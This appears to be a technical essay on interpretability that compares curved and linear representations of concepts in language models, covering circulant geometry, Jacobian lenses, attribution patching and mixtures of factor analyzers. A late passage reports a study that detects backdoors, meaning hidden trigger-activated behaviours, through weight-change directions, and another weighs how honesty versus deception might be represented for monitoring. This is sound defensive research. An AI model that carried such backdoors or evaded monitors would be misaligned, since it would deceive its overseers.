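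Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the shapes by how often words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P_i and P_j their individual frequencies. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec learn a vector for each word, and their training approximately makes the dot product of two vectors match the association score

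log(P_ij / P_iP_j),

which is positive when the words occur together more often than chance. Karkada and colleagues assume a symmetry: for words such as months, the score depends only on the gap between them, so March and April score the same as September and October. They checked this on English Wikipedia, and it holds well.

We can work through the consequences for the seven days. Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the scores for days that are 0, 1, 2 and 3 apart, going the shorter way round the week. The first row of the table of scores is

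s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₃, s₂, s₁,

and each later row is the row above shifted one place to the right. Such a matrix is called circulant. Its eigenvectors, the patterns that the matrix only rescales, are waves. To see this, number the days j = 0 to 6 and multiply the matrix by the pattern cos(2πmj/7), which goes through m cycles in a week. The entry for day j adds up contributions from the days k before and k after it. Both have the score s_k, and

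cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b,

so the result is the original wave times the eigenvalue

λ_m = s₀ + 2s₁cos(2πm/7) + 2s₂cos(4πm/7) + 2s₃cos(6πm/7).

The sine wave with m cycles has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. Provided that no eigenvalue is negative, vectors with the required dot products have coordinates

r_m cos(2πmj/7) and r_m sin(2πmj/7), with r_m = √(2λ_m/7),

for m = 1, 2 and 3, plus a constant that is the same for every day. The pair with m = 1 puts the days on a circle in calendar order. The pairs with m = 2 and m = 3 add faster circles in other planes, and these are the ripples that lift the curve out of the first plane.

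For example, suppose the score is 1 for a day with itself and halves with each day of separation, so the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

| Cycles per week, m | Eigenvalue | Radius r_m | Share of variance between days | Share of squared step, Monday to Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.61 | 60.6% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 22.7% | 33.7% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 16.7% | 38.6% |

A plot of the two leading principal components shows a circle, but nearly three-quarters of the squared length of the step from Monday to Tuesday lies outside its plane. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday are 51 degrees apart in the plane (cosine similarity 0.62) but 104 degrees apart in all six dimensions (cosine similarity −0.25). A "next day" vector fitted on Monday therefore points partly backwards when applied to Tuesday. The scores in this example are invented, and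 the ripples are smaller if the scores fall off more gently. If the score is exactly a cosine of the gap, only the first pair of components is nonzero and the circle is flat.

Real activations contain ripples. When Modell and colleagues plotted a third principal component for the days and months in Mistral 7B, the loop wove up and down through it. Karkada and colleagues found a saddle shape for the months, which is what a wave with two cycles a year looks like when drawn above a circle. Their theory predicts the shapes of the month and year curves both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B. It also accounts for some distortions, such as the kinks in the curve for historical years at the two world wars, where heavy coverage on Wikipedia breaks the symmetry.

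Karkada and colleagues then erased the scores between all pairs of months, leaving no direct information about which months go together. The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle, because other words are tied to seasons. "Ski", for instance, appears near "December" more often than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

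Word embeddings perform no further computation on the months, so the ripples in the months' curve show that curvature can arise without being useful to later layers. The theory applies less directly to language models, because it derives the geometry for fixed word vectors, whereas activations depend on context. Character counts also aren't words with co-occurrence statistics, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has to build the counting curve itself by summing the outputs of several attention heads.

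### How quickly the tangent turns

For a concept with closely spaced values, such as the dates of the year, we can treat the angle θ as continuous and differentiate the coordinates. The tangent's components in pair m are m r_m(−sin mθ, cos mθ), so the cosine similarity between tangents at two points an angle Δ apart is

Σ m²r_m² cos(mΔ) / Σ m²r_m²,

where the sums run over all pairs. Because of the factor m², fast waves that barely show in a plot can have a large effect on the tangent.

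Karkada and colleagues found that the scores for months and years fall roughly exponentially with the gap. In that case, r_m² shrinks like 1/m² for large m, which cancels the factor m², so each additional pair of waves contributes about as much to the tangent as the last. If all pairs contributed equally, the cosine similarity between tangents one month apart would be 0.87 for one pair, 0.46 for three and −0.17 for six.

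With infinitely many pairs, the curve would have no tangent. An exponential has a sharp peak at zero, so the squared distance between nearby points is proportional to the gap, not its square, and the curve is jagged at every scale. This violates Modell and colleagues' assumption that g is smooth. A real model can keep only finitely many waves, so tangents exist, but how far they hold depends on how many waves the model keeps. Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the seasonal circle instead uses a smooth score function, for which the contribution of faster waves shrinks quickly and tangents hold over longer distances.

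A difference of means is an average of tangents. If γ(t) is the activation for value t, then

γ(b) − γ(a) = ∫ γ′(t) dt, from a to b,

which is the average tangent between a and b, times the distance b − a. The same holds for groups of values. Subtracting the mean activation for counts 1 to 75 from the mean for counts 76 to 150 averages the tangents with weights that are largest near 75 and fall to zero at both ends. Fast waves mostly cancel in such an average, since they point one way on one stretch and the opposite way on the next. What remains is the slow trend.

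The curved view can thus explain why global directions often work. A vector fitted on a broad contrast captures the trend and can separate low values from high ones, but it would be poor at turning a count of 42 into 43. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this problem by steering along the fitted curve.

The same waves let a linear probe recover a value from a curve, because a weighted sum of sines can approximate a straight line. If we number the dates of the year from −1 to 1, the best probe on the first pair of waves recovers 61% of the variance in the date, and three pairs recover 83%. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for a one-dimensional concept, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r when the probe uses r principal components, provided that slower waves have larger amplitudes. They saw the predicted decline in Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020. This may be why a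 linear probe recovers the character count so well.

### Honesty and other traits

The main objection is that nearly all of this evidence concerns dates, numbers, colours and similar quantities, whereas people who monitor or steer models usually care about traits such as honesty. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and could not tell whether their method had missed them, whether the features had more than two dimensions, or whether few exist. Modell and colleagues note that their tests need a reasonable first guess at the distances between values, which would be hard to supply for emotions. Mabrok suggests that emotional content might have one coordinate running from negative to positive and another from calm to excited, but offers this as an illustration, not a measurement.

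Even committed supporters leave the question open. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable", but says ordinary steering vectors will work robustly if the geometry of truthfulness turns out to be linear. Bhalla and colleagues, who include Goodfire researchers, describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope, since real activations may not meet the strict mathematical definition.

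Karkada and colleagues' theory also predicts straight directions for some concepts. Earlier work they build on showed that yes-or-no attributes produce parallelograms, as in king, queen, man and woman. They also analyse a vocabulary in which each word has a season and several yes-or-no attributes, all of which affect co-occurrence independently, so the association score is a sum of separate terms. Each yes-or-no attribute then has its own global direction, which is perpendicular to the seasonal circle and identical in January and July. Independence is a strong assumption, as it was in the argument for parallel word differences, but the result shows that curves and global directions can exist in the same model.

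A dataset of true and false statements can't show whether honesty lies along a straight line, like gender, or on a curve, like the time of year, because two averages always lie on a line. A test would need at least three graded levels, such as frank, evasive and deceptive answers to the same questions. If the averages for the middle levels lay farther from the line between the extremes than noise could explain, a single direction would be only an average of the curve's tangents. The theory for ordered values with two ends predicts such an arch when the similarity between values depends only on the gap between them. The slowest wave rises over most of the arch, so one direction would still sort most answers correctly, but the best way to make a frank answer franker could differ from the best way to make a deceptive answer less deceptive. A trait with only a few distinguishable levels would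 probably need a less curved representation than a character count up to 150, as the gentler curves for counts of 1 to 15 in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest.

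## Directions taken from the model's Jacobian

Researchers can also get a direction by differentiating the model, without averaging example activations or fitting a curve to them. If c(h) is a number computed from the activation h, such as the score the model gives the word "joy", its gradient ∇c(h) points in the direction in which c increases fastest. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, gives this direction for every layer in a single backward pass.

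For a word y, the score is λ·γ(y), where λ is the activation after the final normalization and γ(y) is the word's fixed vector. By the chain rule, the gradient at an earlier layer is

∇c(h) = J(h)ᵀγ(y),

where J(h) is the Jacobian of the map from h to λ. Since γ(y) is the same for every input, the direction changes from place to place only because J(h) does. A global direction for the word exists at that layer if J(h)ᵀγ(y) points roughly the same way for all inputs.

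### From Miles Davis to the trumpet

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested how well one Jacobian serves many inputs. They studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet. Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer, and F(s) the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the word after "Miles Davis plays the". Near another subject s₀,

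F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s₀)(s − s₀),

where J is now the Jacobian of F. The right-hand side has the form Ws + b. They averaged W and b over eight subjects of the same relation, then checked whether Ws + b gave the same next word as the full model for other subjects.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this worked for a majority of subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. A linear regression fitted to the same eight examples did worse. A map that added the same vector to every subject also did worse, so "plays the instrument" is not a single direction from musicians to their instruments. For company CEOs, no linear method matched GPT-J's answers more than 6% of the time, even though the model could name the CEOs of 69 companies. Most of the worst relations have names of people or companies as their answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many such names for the model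 to encode them linearly in one layer.

They also ran the map backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the output o′ for a guitarist and solved

WΔs = o′ − o

for the change Δs in the subject's activation. They kept only the larger singular values of W (the factors by which it stretches space along different directions), because inverting the small ones amplifies noise. These edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, whereas the map predicted the model's answer only 59% of the time. A direction can therefore be good enough to change an answer even where the linear map is too inaccurate to predict it.

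The averaged Jacobian underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied W by a constant β, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J. Without this correction, the average was 43% instead of 59%. They attribute the underestimate to layer normalization, which discards changes in the scale of an activation, so a Jacobian may give the right direction of change but the wrong size.

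Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain why the size matters. They write the enlarged map as

mean F(sᵢ) + β · mean J(sᵢ)(s − sᵢ),

where the sᵢ are the subjects used to fit it. The first term is the same for every new subject. If β is too small this term dominates, and the map returns much the same answer for everyone.

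One test of what each term contributes combined the constant term for capitals with the Jacobian term for largest cities, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. This hybrid gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original map, while the constant term alone gave none. The constant term therefore seems to specify the relation, while the Jacobian term seems to supply information about the country that serves both relations. The sample of 22 countries is small, however.

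A further experiment supports this reading. For each type of entity, such as countries or people, Rohweder and colleagues averaged Jacobians using only the prompt "X is known for", which mentions no relation. They recorded how highly the averaged Jacobian ranked the model's answer to each relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the linear maps' success rate, which ranged from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. A relation seems to be nearly linear when the answer is already prominent in the subject's activation.

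The choice of reference subjects can greatly affect the result. When Rohweder and colleagues used J(sᵢ)(s − sᵢ) to read the native language of French speakers, "French" had a median rank of 47 in the vocabulary with eight non-French-speaking references. With eight French-speaking references, the median rank worsened to 665, because the subtraction removed what the subject had in common with them. The version without the subtraction did not have this problem.

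### Why a derivative can miss a large effect

The true change between two subjects is an average of Jacobians along the line between them:

F(s₂) − F(s₁) = ∫ J(s₁ + t(s₂ − s₁))(s₂ − s₁) dt, from t = 0 to 1.

Hernandez and colleagues compared the true change with the estimate from their averaged Jacobian. The true change was about 2.5 times the estimate for athletes' sports and 4.2 times for capitals. The model must therefore respond more strongly between subjects than at them. The Jacobian on the weekday circle follows the same pattern, dipping at each of the seven days.

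The Jacobian can miss the effect of a large change when a quantity is saturated, meaning so near its limit that small changes hardly affect it. Suppose an attention head chooses between two earlier tokens, and z is the difference between their scores. The head gives the first token a weight of σ(z), whose slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). At z = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. Replacing an activation might change z to −2, which lowers the weight to 0.12, but the slope at z = 6 predicts a drop of only about 0.02.

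| Where we take the slope | Slope | Predicted change in weight | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 6, before the replacement | 0.0025 | −0.02 | −0.88 |
| z = 0, where the scores are equal | 0.25 | −2.00 | −0.88 |
| z = −2, after the replacement | 0.105 | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| Average of z = 5, 3, 1 and −1 | 0.111 | −0.89 | −0.88 |

The error matters for attribution patching, a fast way to find the parts of a model responsible for an output. The slow way, activation patching, replaces one activation h with its value h′ from another prompt and runs the model again, once for every part. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once with

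∇c(h)·(h′ − h).

This applies the first-order formula to a step that may not be small. In the example above, it would miss a head that determines the answer. The estimate also depends on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient, although swapping the prompts changes only the sign of the true effect. Averaging gradients at a few points along the step removes most of the error but requires extra passes through the model.

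In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) observed saturation when they blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed near one country and then switched sharply to the other. A derivative taken at either unblended input would suggest that changing the proportions has little effect, and one taken at the switching point would greatly exaggerate the effect.

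### A matrix that is exact for one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructed a matrix that reproduces a single prediction almost exactly. The ordinary Jacobian does not do this. For example, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 use the function Swish(x) = xσ(x) in their layers. At x = 2 its value is 1.76, but its slope is 1.09, and multiplying the slope by 2 gives 2.18. If we freeze σ(x) at its current value of 0.88, the function becomes 0.88x, which gives the correct 1.76.

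Golden did this throughout the network. With the non-linear factor in each activation function, the attention weights and the denominators of the normalization steps all frozen at their values for one input, the rest of the computation is linear. The output is then a sum

y = Σ J⁺ᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the initial vector of the i-th token and J⁺ᵢ is what Golden calls a detached Jacobian. In six families of models with up to 70 billion parameters, the relative error was about one part in a million at 32-bit precision.

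Such a matrix is less accurate at nearby inputs than an ordinary tangent. At x = 3, Swish is 2.86. The tangent line from x = 2 gives 2.85, while the frozen version gives 2.64 because it leaves out the change in σ(x). Golden notes that the matrices for the whole model likewise reproduce the output only at the exact input they were computed for, so every new text needs new ones. "Locally linear" in the paper's title therefore has a narrower meaning than it does for a tangent to a surface.

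In networks with ReLU activations (which set negative numbers to zero) and no constant terms, the ordinary Jacobian times the input gives the exact output. The same Jacobian can hold for every input in a region, which makes the network linear within that region. The functions Golden froze vary smoothly, so a transformer built from them generally has no such regions.

The exact fit is weak evidence by itself, because for any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps one to the other. The detached Jacobians are more informative because they come from the model's own weights. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that a few singular vectors accounted for most of each matrix in Llama 3.2 3B. Some input singular vectors corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and some output singular vectors corresponded to candidates for the next word, such as "most".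 These are directions for explaining one prediction, and steering with them would change the factors that the method holds fixed.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged Jacobians over unrelated texts in order to remove what is specific to any one of them. For each layer ℓ, their Jacobian lens is the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average runs over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Later positions matter because a concept present at one token may affect a word much further on.

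To read an activation, they skip the remaining layers and compute

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh)),

where the rows of W_U are the word vectors γ(y). The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say now or later. Unlike the maps for relations, the lens has no constant term.

Each word y thus has one vector per layer, v_y = J_ℓᵀγ(y). As the supplement to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out, this is exactly the direction with the steepest average first-order effect across contexts. If Jᵢ is the Jacobian in context i, then

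mean [γ(y)·Jᵢδ] = γ(y)·(mean Jᵢ)δ = v_y·δ.

In any particular context, a different direction may be steeper.

The vectors also allow one concept to replace another. Let V be the matrix with columns v_a and v_b. The coordinates of h along these two vectors are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, and swapping the two entries of c to get c′ gives the new activation

h + V(c′ − c).

For instance, if the coordinates for "France" and "China" are 3 and 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3, while the component of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. The size of the change depends on h, whereas ordinary steering adds the same αv to every activation.

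Most of the tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the concepts to work out the answers, and that the "spider" vector didn't work only because it resembled the vector for "8".

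Another experiment tested whether one vector works in many contexts, as a global direction should. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about a country's capital, language or continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original activation had low cosine similarity with the concept's vector, so in some failures the model may represent the concept along another direction.

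The lens also helps to show which part of a difference-of-means vector changes a model's answers. In a test on 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate concept, each vector was the mean activation for one intermediate minus the mean for all of them. Each vector was then split into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when later layers were prevented from bringing the concept back into the lens part. Most of the vector was therefore of little use for changing these answers.

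The model also uses the same information in ways that do not depend on these directions. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage changed the language it named, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. When the model continued text of a fixed width, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Mapping counts in the forties to counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect the line breaks. So the averaged Jacobian misses the kind of information that the rippled curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku carries, at least while the model uses it only to break lines.

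### Choices and limits

Two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens, also turn activations into words. The logit lens applies W_U directly to h, which assumes that J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The tuned lens fits a linear map that predicts the model's final output. Of the three lenses, the tuned lens is the best at predicting the next word and the Jacobian lens is the worst. But on questions with intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to show the answer too early. Its fitted map can rely on anything that usually accompanies an answer, whereas the derivative in the Jacobian lens measures the effect of changing only the activation. Removing the Jacobian lens's vector for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's vector.

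The method is not very sensitive to its settings. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried medians instead of means, counted only present or only future tokens, and stopped gradients from flowing through the attention weights, which slightly increased the causal effects. They also varied the texts. Ten prompts were enough to beat both older lenses, and more prompts helped modestly.

The restriction to single tokens is more serious. "Blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black", and some concepts may have no suitable word. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues do not know whether these layers lack such concepts or the averaged Jacobian fails to detect them.

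The vectors can also be useful for concepts other than facts about countries, as long as those concepts have words. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, multiplied the vectors of words for doubt and certainty by J_ℓᵀ and subtracted one group from the other. The resulting directions helped predict which answers from three reasoning models were wrong, and steering along them could make a model hesitate on simple questions.

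### What survives the average

It may seem surprising that an average works when a concept's local directions differ as much between contexts as they did in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. Suppose that each gradient is the sum of a shared vector and an independent error, with all errors equally long, and that two gradients have a cosine similarity of ρ. The average of n gradients then has a cosine similarity with the shared vector of about

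√(nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

For ρ = 0.2, this is 0.45 for one context, 0.85 for ten and 0.998 for a thousand, which fits the finding that a few prompts are nearly enough. But the shared vector's similarity to any single context's gradient stays at √0.2, or 0.45, no matter how many contexts are averaged. A small step along the shared vector therefore has 45% of the effect of an equally long step along that context's own gradient.

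Averaging also fails if the local directions cancel, as those for "one day later" do around the weekday circle. A direction that makes the model more likely to say "Wednesday" could remain after the same averaging. The lens, which has one vector per word, is therefore better suited to identifying a position on a curve than to moving along it.

Under certain assumptions, averaging gradients gives the same direction as comparing means. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use this to justify a version of the lens for longer words. Let g(x) be the probability of word w when the activation is x. If activations follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, a result called Stein's lemma states that

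E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹E[g(x)(x − μ)].

In one dimension, this follows from integration by parts, since the derivative of the normal density is the density times −(x − μ)/σ². The expectation on the right equals the overall probability of w times μ_w − μ, where μ_w is the mean activation when w comes next. The average gradient is therefore proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ).

This is a difference of means corrected for how activations vary, and it is the standard linear direction for separating contexts where w comes next from other contexts. A fixed direction can therefore summarize a function that is not linear anywhere.

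Real activations are not normally distributed, but directions calculated this way performed about as well as the Jacobian lens on single-token concepts and better on longer ones. For example, swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, these directions sometimes showed the answer too early.

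*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites a study by Ostrow and colleagues in which the Jacobian lens favoured directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. The paper also describes the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey that sorts activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each. The J++-lens then combines the eight matrices using weights chosen to reveal known intermediate steps in a set of test questions. It also calculates the derivatives in a way that reduces noise.

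Petrowitsch and colleagues used both lenses to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a secret trigger. They found the directions in which training had changed the weights of Qwen3.5-4B most, translated them into words, and checked how highly a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked. The J++-lens ranked it higher than the logit lens in all 12 settings and higher than the Jacobian lens in 11. The Jacobian lens rarely improved the overall ranking, because it promoted the same unrelated words in many layers. When they translated differences in activations instead of weights, both lenses gave mixed results.

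These results suggest that a plain average includes contexts that should count for little. They do not show how much clustering itself helps, because the J++-lens also changes the weights and the derivatives. The J++-lens combines the clusters' Jacobians into a single matrix and applies it to every activation, even one from a cluster whose own Jacobian received a negative weight.

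## Directions fitted separately in each region of activation space

A researcher can give each cluster its own centre and its own few directions, rather than merging the results from different clusters into one matrix as the J++-lens does. The resulting flat pieces together cover a curved surface. Fitting them requires only a large sample of activations, and no derivatives. Shafran and colleagues fit these pieces with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s.

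### A centre and a few directions per region

An MFA describes the activations in region k as

h = μ_k + W_k z + ε.

The centroid μ_k gives the region's location. The matrix W_k has one column for each local direction, z holds independent normal variables that set how far h moves along each column, and ε is noise, independent in each of the d coordinates. If Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances, the activations in the region have the covariance

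C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ.

Each region k is an ellipsoid without a sharp boundary, stretched along the columns of the matrix W_k. These columns span a fitted subspace that plays the role of a tangent space. Training adjusts W_k, the region's other parameters, and the share π_k of activations in each region to make the sampled activations as probable as possible.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an activation belongs to region k:

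p(k | h) = π_k N(h; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(h; μ_j, C_j),

where N is the normal density. The nearest centroid does not always win. Suppose two equally common regions lie along a line, one centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3 and the other at 5 with a standard deviation of 1. An activation at 3 is closer to the centre at 5, but it is two standard deviations from that centre and only one from the other. The wider region gets a probability of 60%.

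Within a region, the best estimate of z is

ẑ = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹W_kᵀΨ⁻¹(h − μ_k).

With a single direction w and noise variance ψ, the estimate ẑ reduces to w·(h − μ_k)/(|w|² + ψ), an ordinary projection that shrinks towards zero as ψ grows. The activation h is approximately μ_k + W_kẑ, or a weighted average of such sums if several regions are plausible.

Only the subspace spanned by the columns of W_k is well defined. The individual columns have no fixed meaning because rotating them among themselves leaves W_kW_kᵀ, and therefore the fit, unchanged.

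### Topics, words and concepts

Shafran and colleagues fitted MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations and ten directions per region. Some regions cover a broad theme. Moving an activation towards the centroid of one such region in Llama makes words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, while the region's local directions separate fantasy, television and detective stories. Other regions are narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose directions separate sports leagues from government committees.

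With more regions, most of Gemma's were narrow and tied to particular tokens, while most of Llama's stayed broad even at 32,000 regions. A concept often spans several regions. Emotion, for example, has separate but nearby regions for happiness and surprise. Based on a language model's judgments of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. Proximity is therefore only a rough sign that regions belong to the same concept.

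The fit captures whatever varies most among activations, which seems to be mostly topic and wording. A trait such as honesty can come up in any topic, so it would probably appear as a direction within many regions rather than as a region of its own. Finding it would then require honest and deceptive examples from every region, unless the direction is much the same in all of them, as the global view predicts.

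### Moving to a region and moving within it

An MFA offers two ways to steer. One moves the activation part of the way to a centroid, and the other adds an offset along the local directions:

h ← (1 − α)h + αμ_k,

h ← h + W_kv.

The step towards a centroid μ_k is α(μ_k − h), so its direction depends on the starting activation h. On the idealized weekday circle of radius R, moving halfway from Monday to Wednesday's centroid gives an activation at Tuesday's angle, 0.38R inside the circle. At α = 1, every activation ends exactly at Wednesday's centroid, which erases all other information about the context, so useful values of α are smaller.

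Shafran and colleagues compared steering by moving activations towards a point with steering by adding a vector. On Gemma's layer 18, moving towards centroids scored 0.24 on average, while adding the centroids as steering vectors scored 0.12. Directions from a sparse autoencoder scored slightly higher when added (0.195) than when used as destinations (0.177).

The main test sampled 250 regions or dictionary directions for each setting and had the models continue "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The MFA's median combined score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although it did poorly at Llama's layer 8. It also beat differences of means in most settings. Asking for the concept in the prompt did better than the MFA, as did ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction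 from labelled examples. The MFA's text was slightly less fluent, and adding regions did not consistently help.

These scores measure how well each MFA centroid expressed its own region's theme and each dictionary direction its own published description, so they compare different concepts. A broad theme such as superheroes may be easier to express. Shafran and colleagues also report, from examples only, that adding a region's local direction often promotes the same sub-theme when the starting activation lies outside the region, which fits poorly with a strictly local view.

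### Whether the pieces need to be local

A localization benchmark gives a better comparison because every method is tested on the same variables. A method has to find the part of an activation that carries one variable, and changing that part should change the model's answer as intended. The variables are the continent, language and country associated with an entity and, for multiple-choice questions, a pointer to the position of the correct answer. DBM uses labels to select coordinates, or to select among the directions found by the MFA and the sparse autoencoder. DAS uses labels to learn a subspace. The scores are percentages.

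| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
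| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the sparse autoencoder on every task and beat DAS on continents. But a single factor analyzer, with one centre and one set of directions for the whole space, matched the MFA on continents, languages and countries, so dividing the space into regions did not help on those three tasks.

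On answer positions, the single factor analyzer scored only about 35% in both models. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that harder tasks need local directions. The comparison is uneven, because the single analyzer had 25 or 50 directions and the MFA had that many in each of at least 100 regions. PCA (principal component analysis), which also uses one set of directions for the whole space, came within three points of the MFA on Gemma and beat it on Llama, so the task may need many directions without needing local ones. Centroids alone are not enough, since the MFA's score on Gemma fell from 80% to 39% when Shafran and colleagues removed the local directions.

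### A field of probes for a mean

*The Shape of Beliefs*, by Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues, uses a concept with known, finely graded values. The prompts list whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. After about 100 numbers, Llama-3.2-1B's probabilities for the next number closely match the distribution. Varying m from 300 to 700 with s fixed at 100 moves the activation along a curve, and varying s from 20 to 200 with m fixed at 500 moves it along a second curve at right angles to the first.

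Sarfati and colleagues trained linear field probes to read the mean. The probes are vectors w_m, one for each of the nine means 300, 350, …, 700, and the predicted mean is the one with the highest score w_m·h. Accuracy rose from 87% in the earliest layer to 99% in the last. Neighbouring probes pointed in similar directions, and a vector interpolated between the probes for 300 and 400 resembled the trained probe for 350. An ordinary classifier for cats, dogs and horses would not have this smooth structure.

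Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe only to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350, then applied it to other neighbouring pairs. Its accuracy fell as the pairs moved further away, so the direction that separates low means does not separate high ones. They call this evidence against a single global direction. However, the nine probes are fixed vectors that work together over the whole range, and a few principal directions account for most of the variation among them, so a defender of global directions could still describe the mean as a linear code in several dimensions.

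### Steering the mean without changing the spread

Sarfati and colleagues tried to turn a prediction centred on 300 into one centred on 500. Adding half the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300 moved the prediction to 500 but made it much wider. Moving along a spline through the centroids, as Wurgaft and colleagues also do, kept the spread near 100. Steering with the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 changed the spread, while following a path based on interpolated probes preserved it, but only when the prediction's mean was between about 300 and 500.

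It is surprising that the straight path fails here, because the activations come from the last layer, where log-odds are linear apart from the final normalization. The log-probability of a number x under a normal distribution is −(x − m)²/2s² plus a constant. Averaging this expression for means of 300 and 700 gives, up to a constant,

−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²]/4s² = −(x − 500)²/2s² + constant,

which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same spread. If the model's distributions were exactly normal, the halfway point should have had the right spread. Normalization would, if anything, make the prediction narrower. The average of two equally long activations is shorter than either, so normalization lengthens it again and magnifies the differences between log-probabilities.

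The most likely cause is therefore the model's probabilities for very unlikely numbers. If these probabilities stop falling three standard deviations from the mean, the spread is about 120 at either end of the straight path but about 230 halfway along it. These tails hardly affect the prediction at the ends, but the prediction halfway depends on both. On this account, straight steering fails because the model assigns imprecise probabilities to numbers it rarely predicts. The failure is still real, but it may not occur for concepts whose values do not depend on such tails.

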